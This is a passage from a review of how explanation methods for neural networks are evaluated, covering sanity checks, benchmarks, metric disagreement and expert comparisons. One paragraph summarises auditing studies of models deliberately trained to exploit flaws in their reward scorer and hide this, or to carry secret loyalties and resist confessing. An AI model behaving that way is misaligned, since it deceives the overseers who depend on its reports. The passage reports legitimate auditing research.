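A saliency map can also stay the same for a good reason when a trained network is replaced by a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond to it. They designed tasks in which the trained network has to rely on a particular part of the image. One task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Plain gradients also passed.

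Yona and Greenfeld mainly present example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish one method from another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, show that the test can also reward a useless explanation. Researchers often compare maps *A* and *B* with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

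(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. With variances of 1 and a tiny C, a covariance of 0.5 makes the factor about 0.5. If both maps are unrelated random noise, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the factor. Low similarity after randomisation counts as good, so a method that draws random numbers gets an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

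Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the plain surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the probability that random weights let the weaker group overtake a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

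Several of these researchers had a stake in the outcome because they helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on randomisation tests and well on removal tests. Their argument about noise holds regardless, because anyone can check it from the formula. The researchers still accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the randomisation test to check whether randomisation changes an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

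Researchers still run the test, often in altered form. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes one version that averages over noisy samples and another that replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions. The choice of measure can change the result. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network, the maps produced by the SplitLRP method stayed almost the same as measured by rank correlation (about 1.00) and edge directions (about 0.99), but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

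The results are also easy to misread. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised the top two blocks of a network that recognises crop diseases. SmoothGrad maps then had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that much of a SmoothGrad map reflects low-level image structure, regardless of what the classifier learned. But SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.23 once the randomisation reached the middle layers, and it would have stayed high if it were due to image structure alone. SmoothGrad may depend mostly on what the earlier layers learned.

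*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares explanations from a trained weather-forecasting network with those from random models. It adds a baseline by also comparing the random models' explanations with one another, which shows how much similarity the input and architecture produce without any learning. Integrated gradients passed because the trained model's explanations were less similar to the random models' explanations than the random models' explanations were to one another.

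Sarpong and Commey describe passing such checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights and reported the output as feature scores would pass.

### An answer about the model or about the data

To find out whether an explanation is right, researchers need to know more than that it should change. They also have to decide whether the right answer concerns the model or the data. Suppose a farm weighs fruit in crates. Let y be the weight of the fruit and n the weight of the crate, which is independent of y. The scale records the total, and a label gives the crate's weight:

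x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n, f = x₁ − x₂ = y

The model *f* is always right, and it needs x₂ for this. Yet x₂ alone carries no information about y, since a heavy crate is as likely as a light one to hold a lot of fruit. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps only by removing noise from another variable.

For example, suppose y and n are deviations from their averages, each normally distributed with variance 1. A load with y = 1 and n = 3 then has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1.

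| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, marginal averaging | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, conditional averaging | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Correlation with y over all loads | 0.71 | 0 |

Even conditional averaging, which measures the information features provide, gives x₂ a nonzero score. Learning x₂ first leaves the expected output at 0. But if x₁ = 4 is already known, the expected output is 2, and learning that the crate is heavy lowers it to 1. The score for x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0 and −1, which is −0.5.

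Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that most of the methods they studied give such a variable non-zero importance, which they regard as a serious limit on what users may conclude. It is a serious limit for users who want to know which measurements are related to the fruit's weight. But post-hoc interpretability is about the model, and the model does use x₂, since shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. A non-zero score for x₂ is therefore correct, though it would be a mistake to conclude from it that x₂ is related to the fruit's weight.

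### Benchmarks with built-in answers

A benchmark that takes its answers from the data can mark correct explanations as wrong. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. In the hardest task, the rule for the label involved products of features. He calculated the right scores from the rule and compared each method's ranking with them.

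On the linear task, the average rank correlation was 0.70 for LIME, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients. On the task with products, the correlations fell to 0.23 for LIME, 0.47 for SHAP and 0.43 for integrated gradients. On that task, SHAP also gave half of its total attribution to features that had no effect on the label, and LIME gave 63%. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, which filters each gradient to keep the directions that matter across the training data, had the highest correlation on all three tasks.

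However, the labels contained random noise, and the network for the hardest task memorised all of its training labels but classified only 84% of new cases correctly. To memorise noise, a network has to depart from the rule, and it could use the 14 irrelevant features to do so. A method that correctly reported such use would score lower, while one that filters out weak directions would score higher. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes more generally that answers derived from artificial data are trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand. Katakam left out misclassified cases because the model may have used other features there, but the same may be true of cases it classified correctly. On real income data, where he used ROAR, AGOP-IxG came last, though all five methods were within 0.007 of one another.

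*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) derives the right answer from the model's behaviour. It starts from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. A part's importance is how much the model's output drops when the researchers remove that part. In the original FunnyBirds design, the training images include birds with missing parts, so wingless birds resemble inputs the model was trained on. The researchers turned the birds into silhouettes, traced each outline as a time series, and added a separate table with three features.

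One score used in these tests takes the smaller of each component's true and reported shares and adds these up, so a perfect explanation scores 1. If two components each have a true share of 0.5 and an explanation reports 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
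| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

LIME has the lowest silhouette score in this table, but it was the best of the methods at separating important regions from random ones, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It assigns importance to patches of the picture, which helps it avoid the background but does not help it distinguish a wing from a beak. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the metric, even when the right answer is known.

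A simpler explanation for the gradient's near-perfect score is that a feature's true importance in the table is the change in output when its value drops by one step of 0.01, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Like the gradient, this measure gives a feature no importance where the model's output has levelled off. Kernel SHAP measures something different because it compares the input with a reference of zero. Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of its low score, since three features give only eight sets to evaluate and the researchers allowed 25 samples. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see the results as support for the theorem that no method is best everywhere. The table also shows that a benchmark's definition of true importance can determine which method scores best.

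### Planted shortcuts

The bank's data scientist needs to find out when a model has learned the wrong thing, and planting a shortcut in the training data comes closer to testing this. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of pictures of empty sky or bamboo as birds or dogs respectively, so the researchers knew that it used the background. They compared the output of 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer.

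The strict version puts all the importance on the background, spread evenly. Thirteen methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, and two variants of SmoothGrad had less than 0.08. The relaxed version weights the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this version, and one of those two SmoothGrad variants scored highest. Because the relaxed version partly compares a method with itself, these high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Still, most methods placed importance on the background.

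The same methods did not reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, and the maps for mislabelled images closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). This result may overstate the methods' failure. The network matched 93.2% of its training labels, so it had learned some of the wrong ones but not necessarily most. Where it still classified a mislabelled image correctly, the maps should have been similar. A fairer test would use only the images that the network had learned to misclassify.

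In the bird experiment the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the planted class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class. They tested four attribution methods, concept activation vectors and a technique that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction, and asked three questions:

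- If the user knows the shortcut and explains an image that contains it, does the explanation point to it?
- If the user sees only images without the shortcut, do the explanations differ from those of a normal model?
- If a normal model receives an image with the shortcut, does the explanation wrongly blame the shortcut?

The attribution methods and concept vectors revealed the tag and stripe shortcuts when the user already knew about them, but were less effective for the blur. Attribution methods were also prone to false alarms. When the user did not know about the shortcut, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the two kinds of model.

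That last result partly follows from the design. If an X-ray has no tag, a model that relies on tags may treat it much as a normal model would, and a faithful local explanation would then look the same for both. The data scientist could do better by generating explanations for a varied sample of training images, some of which would contain the tag. She would still have to recognise the tag as a problem, and this is harder when the shortcut is a blur instead. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It uses a score that compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

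### Tests of methods that read a network's internals

Researchers also test sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations using a few active features, against known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

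They also ran a randomisation test on real activations, freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values and training only the rest. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing the network's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had similarly found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, that automated interpretability scores were about as good for language models with random weights as for trained ones. Such scores therefore can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

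*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks for which the right answer could be labelled: detecting whether a text contained a given concept, and steering a language model into writing about it. One of the best detectors came from subtracting the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. For steering, a written instruction in the prompt worked better than every method that altered activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The best detectors learned from labelled examples of each concept, so the result fits Nanda's observation that simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

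*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. One uses a planted shortcut: researchers train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always coincide, delete the autoencoder features related to gender, and check whether the classifier identifies professions correctly in balanced data. Better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, did not reliably bring better results on practical ones. A design called Matryoshka did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

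The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods by intervening on a model's activations. In an addition problem, for example, a method has to find where a language model represents the carried digit. The researchers then copy that part of the activations from one problem into another and check whether the answer changes as it should. A method trained on examples of such swaps did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons, which are the relevant baseline because they need no extra training.

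In the most realistic tests, researchers hide a whole behaviour in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had its weights and training data, and found the objective using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams also had the training data, their success does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

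*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different tools help an automated investigator find hidden behaviours in language models. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model in varied ways. Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the investigator, which did not always use the evidence well.

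### From planted answers to natural ones

A method that misses a strong, simple shortcut planted in a model is unlikely to find a weak one. Success on such a test is harder to extrapolate. The 2022 X-ray experiment compared models that the shortcut swayed in more than 85% of cases with models that it swayed in fewer than 10%. A model trained on ordinary hospital data could easily fall between these extremes, relying a little on a tag and also on several other doubtful signals.

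How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that learned it from example conversations, and further training not to confess made models harder to investigate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that brief training on one topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, enough to reveal the topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened this trace. A behaviour that emerged gradually throughout training may leave no such trace, so a method that relies on it could find planted behaviours but miss those that arose naturally.

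*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses artificial images, in which geometric shapes are placed on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The paper treats the shapes as the right answer because it assumes that the network must use them, since the backgrounds do not help. It explains that an outline of a real bird could not serve the same purpose, because a network may recognise birds partly by their surroundings. For real photographs, researchers can instead change the part of the picture that the explanation marks as important, for instance by moving the bird to a different background, and check whether the prediction changes.

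## Studies that compare the benchmarks with one another

When the correct explanation isn't known, a data scientist might run several explanation methods and trust whatever they agree on. She might also score the methods on several benchmarks and use the one that does best overall. Researchers have tested how much the methods agree with one another and how much the benchmarks agree.

### Disagreement between methods

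For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one thought it pointless to compare the sizes of scores from different methods. They instead compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

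The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal assigns +0.09 to debt ratio, +0.05 to late payments and −0.02 to income, and another assigns +0.07 to debt ratio, +0.04 to income and +0.03 to late payments.

| Measure | What it reports | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 1/3 |
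| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The models predicted COMPAS risk groups, credit risk for German loan applicants, the topics of news articles and the contents of photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

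Feature agreement was somewhat higher on the COMPAS data, but the measure compared the top five features and the dataset has only seven. Two lists of five chosen at random would share 71% of their features on average.

Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers kept adding samples until the explanations converged. For COMPAS, they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 sets of features. The pattern of agreement between methods is a better clue to the cause. Gradients matched SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input matched integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

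The first two methods report slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by feature values. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Multiplying by the input gives (2, 5), which ranks x₂ first. The rankings differ even though the model is linear and both explanations are true. Disagreement may also grow with a model's complexity, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, because true explanations become harder to produce.

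The units that a method scores also matter. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched intuition. One participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data.

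The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements or no way of resolving them. This figure is based on the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two proposed using a metric.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This changes the model, so it is not a post-hoc remedy. The methods' agreement also can't serve as independent evidence, because the model was trained to produce it.

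### Are the metrics reliable?

The two participants who would use a metric need one that gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with statistics from psychology, where examiners cannot directly observe the trait they are measuring either. They treated each photograph as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

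α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every photograph ranks the methods in the same order, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. The researchers compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, all classified by one network. They scored the methods with deletion tests and with the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when that pixel alone changes. The highest α was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

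A user therefore can't assume that the method with the best average will also be best for the next photograph. But even an accurate metric will have a low α if different methods really do suit different photographs. A high α also doesn't prove that a metric works, since one that always ranked methods alphabetically would score 1.

The edge detector provides clearer evidence of a fault in the test. It does not use the network at all. It ranked low when the researchers deleted the most important pixels first, but it was among the best when they deleted the least important first. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. This version of the test therefore gives high scores to maps that resemble outlines, whether or not they describe the model.

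The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. For a given saliency method, there was a correlation of between 0.00 and 0.34 between the single-pixel measure and the measure that deletes the most important pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, so they present these results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on three networks by scoring nine saliency methods and three dummy methods that ignore the model: random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They measured the agreement between two metrics with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that both metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means that the two metrics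 order 90% of pairs the same way.

For some properties other than faithfulness, metrics of the same property were nearly interchangeable. Two measures of how concentrated a map is, for example, had a τ of at least 0.94 on every network. But no two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated on all three networks. The faithfulness metrics may still be related, because the study ranked only 12 methods and could have missed moderate correlations.

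The choice of black, white or random values to replace deleted pixels could also change a metric's ranking of the methods almost completely, with τ sometimes below 0.2. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies badly. A good ranking for the blob may be partly justified, because photographers often put their subject in the middle. That doesn't explain why two deletion metrics ranked the random map well for one type of network, perhaps because scattered deletions produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

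Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, apply the same reliability tests to metrics that rely on knowing part of the correct explanation in advance. They arrange four photographs in a square, with two showing the class being explained, and calculate how much of the positive attribution falls on those two. This avoids deleting pixels, but it assumes that the network finds its evidence for a class in the photographs of that class.

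### LATEC

The largest comparison here is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which represent an object as points in space. For each kind of data, the researchers used three datasets and three network designs. They tested 17 explanation methods, but some work only with certain networks or data, so there were 378 combinations of dataset, network and method. They scored each one with 20 metrics, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

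Of the 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is. Klein and colleagues ranked the methods by each metric and checked whether metrics for the same property gave a method similar ranks. On images, the six stability metrics ranked integrated gradients 1st, 1st, 11th, 12th, 12th and 13th. These ranks have a standard deviation of 5.2, slightly more than the standard deviation of about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17.

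For every method and property, the researchers used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, this was true in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. It was true in only about 27% of cases for four other methods:

- occlusion;
- gradients multiplied by the input;
- Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that does not use gradients;
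- DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network.

Because the researchers set the significance level at 10%, random ranks would pass about 10% of the tests. A rate of 27% is therefore better than chance, but in most cases the metrics' ranks did not differ significantly from random ones. This does not show that the ranks were random, particularly for complexity, where the test used only three ranks. Ranks can also be consistent but low. On images, the faithfulness metrics mostly agreed in placing Kernel SHAP near the bottom, around 14th out of 17 on average.

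Expected Gradients performed best overall. It averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs, so the user does not have to choose one. Klein and colleagues report that it is consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability, and they recommend it as a first choice. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it.

Their results are more mixed than that recommendation suggests. On images, Expected Gradients ranked first on the insertion test but 11th on infidelity and last on all three complexity metrics. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from random ranks. The complexity result may not matter much, because Klein and colleagues distrust those metrics, which treat every pixel separately and so count a coarse map with one clear bright area as complex.

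Some rankings changed greatly with the kind of data. LIME, for example, had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds. Within one kind of data, Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over from one dataset or network to another, whereas Stassin and colleagues found that faithfulness rankings varied widely. These findings may be compatible, because LATEC combines many results before ranking, which smooths out differences. Klein and colleagues also expect rankings to carry over only between similar datasets, and ImageNet photographs are not very similar to the tiny images in CIFAR-10.

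Doubts about faithfulness metrics continued after LATEC. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which concluded that some of these metrics were too unreliable for real use.

### Two exact scores, opposite rankings

Metrics can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong in the measurement. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for explanations that select a set of features *R*, such as the important words in a text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when those features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, and lower is better:

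comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

For example, the model f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5x₃ outputs 1.5 at (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. In a loan model, x₁ and x₂ could be two serious warning signs that together have the same effect as either one alone, and x₃ could be a minor warning sign.

| Feature named | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with only it | Sufficiency |
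|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

x₃ is the best explanation on comprehensiveness, because x₂ makes up for the loss of x₁, but the worst on sufficiency, because x₁ alone produces more of the output. Assuming the model was trained on all these combinations, the calculations involve no sampling and no unfamiliar inputs, so more data would not bring the two scores closer together.

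The conflict remains when the explanation can name two features. Naming x₁ and x₂ gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Naming x₁ and x₃ gives 0.5 and 0, which is worse on comprehensiveness and better on sufficiency. Shapley values don't resolve the conflict either, since they give each of the three features 0.5.

### Different questions or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but an explanation such as "x₁" is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on x₁ or that x₁ is enough to support the output. In the example, the first claim is false and the second is largely true.

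They write a faithfulness metric as

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* the input and *s* the model's score for the output being explained. The distribution ν determines which comparisons to make, and each comparison ω supplies an altered input. The rule ℓ assesses the model's scores on the original and altered inputs according to what the explanation is taken to claim. Finally, A combines the assessments, usually by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues call this formula the faithfulness functional and express eight existing metrics in it, including these five:

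| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | A large drop | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | A small drop | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed, one more each time | Large drops | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Changes in score that match the attributions | Average squared error |
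| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger total attributions | Correlation |

They say two metrics conflict if, for some model and input, the metrics rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another. The proof uses one model with four on/off features and three attributions, each of which scores best on a different metric. The model is an ordinary one, in that switching on a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do.

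Alternatively, all the metrics may measure one underlying quantity, each with some error. Averaging them would then be the right response. If 11 metrics had independent errors of the same size, their average would typically have an error about 3.3 times smaller than a single metric's. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their formula reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics define different quantities rather than measuring the same one with different accuracy.

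That reply works for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the formula could make a defect look like a legitimate difference of purpose. When pixels are deleted by turning them black or white, both colours stand for missing information, and hardly anyone wants to know how a network responds to white pixels in particular. If the two colours produce different rankings, it is reasonable to call the difference an error, even though someone could describe them as two specifications. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value can be either a specification or a source of error, depending on the setting.

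A practical way to separate the two is to ask whether anyone would still care about the difference if the measurement were perfect. An applicant who suspects a mistake in her records wants to know which entry would change her score if she corrected it, so she needs comprehensiveness. A regulator who asks whether the stated reasons could support the refusal by themselves needs sufficiency. Neither has a reason to prefer one filler value over another.

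### What this means for a leaderboard

If disagreement between metrics is mostly error, a leaderboard should combine as many metrics as possible. Klein and colleagues take this approach further than most by publishing the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks. They regard disagreement as information about a method, not only as noise, and encourage readers to look at the separate metrics. But an average rank still makes it tempting to pick the method at the top.

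In the three-feature example, averaging the ranks hides the conflict between the metrics. Comprehensiveness ranks x₃ first and the other two joint second, at 2.5 each. Sufficiency ranks x₁ and x₂ joint first, at 1.5 each, and x₃ third. Every feature then has an average rank of 2, so the leaderboard shows a three-way tie. If we add a second metric that also measures the drop after removal, x₃ comes first with an average of 1.67, against 2.17 for the others, even though the model and the explanations have not changed.

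The same thing can happen in a large benchmark such as LATEC. Five of its 11 faithfulness metrics delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, while the insertion metric restores them. Averaging all 11 therefore gives more weight to whether the output depends on those features than to whether they are enough to support it. Averaging also does not remove any errors that the deletion tests share, such as those caused by unfamiliar inputs.

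According to Shanklin and colleagues, a leaderboard needs a separate ranking for each claim, along with the comparisons and the rule for combining them. They add that whether a metric is suitable depends on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it, citing the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants as an example. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that no test indicates whether a saliency method is valid regardless of the task, because the method, model and task interact.

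Averaging is still useful within each ranking. The organisers could run a deletion test with several filler colours and publish the average and its spread, since the choice of colour doesn't matter to users. They could also include an edge detector and a random map in every ranking. If either finished near the top, users would know not to choose a method by that ranking.

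## Experiments with people

A minority of papers test their methods on people as well as on benchmarks that need no human reader, because users such as loan officers have to read explanations and act on them. In some of these studies, experts mark what an explanation should show. In others, participants predict the model's output or make decisions with its help.

### Agreement with experts

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps with reference outlines that two radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. Three other radiologists drew their own outlines, to show how closely one group of experts matches another. The researchers outlined the brightest areas of each saliency map and measured their overlap with the reference. They also recorded a hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point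 fell inside the reference outline.

All seven saliency methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but across ten kinds of finding its hit rate was on average 29.4% below the radiologists'. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% (95% confidence interval 59.1% to 87.5%). The reference is imprecise. Even for an enlarged heart, where the two groups of radiologists agreed most closely, their average overlap was only 0.72 out of 1.

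These figures don't show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful, because, as Saporta and colleagues point out, a map can miss an abnormality if the method misrepresents the network, if the network relied on something else in the image, or both. Their network was very good at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it would score the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But the overlap between the Grad-CAM outlines and the devices was only 0.163. The network may have recognised these patients from other signs, or Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid, stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, may have been too coarse to trace a thin tube.

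Close agreement with experts would be just as hard to interpret. The heart is in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a map that ignored the network and always marked that place would agree well with the radiologists. A faithful map shows what the network used, so it matches the experts' outlines of the disease only if the network used the diseased area. Whether it did is often what the explanation was supposed to find out.

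In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the two properties separately. Their network used scans to predict how long patients would live without the cancer returning. They ranked 13 explanation methods on the scans of 163 patients, using ten faithfulness metrics and six plausibility metrics. The plausibility metrics compare the map each method produces with the outline of the tumour, so no clinician judged the maps. The table gives average ranks for five of the methods, where 1 is best.

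| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Gradient | 8.4 | 4.7 |

Score-CAM had the best average for faithfulness and one of the worst for plausibility, while the gradient showed nearly the reverse pattern. Over all 13 methods, the rank correlation between the two averages is about −0.02, so a doctor who chose the map that best matched the tumour would learn almost nothing about its faithfulness score. The faithfulness scores are also uncertain, because each method's ranks had a standard deviation between 3.5 and 5.0, compared with about 3.7 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13.

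Ma and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and DeepLIFT because these methods ranked high on both properties. They attribute the explanations' good match with the tumour partly to the network's ability to locate features. But they had averaged each scan with the tumour outline before giving it to the network, which made the tumour brighter. The three methods that ranked best for plausibility were integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT. All three scale their scores by a pixel's value or its distance from a reference, so they would tend to highlight a bright tumour even if the network made little use of it.

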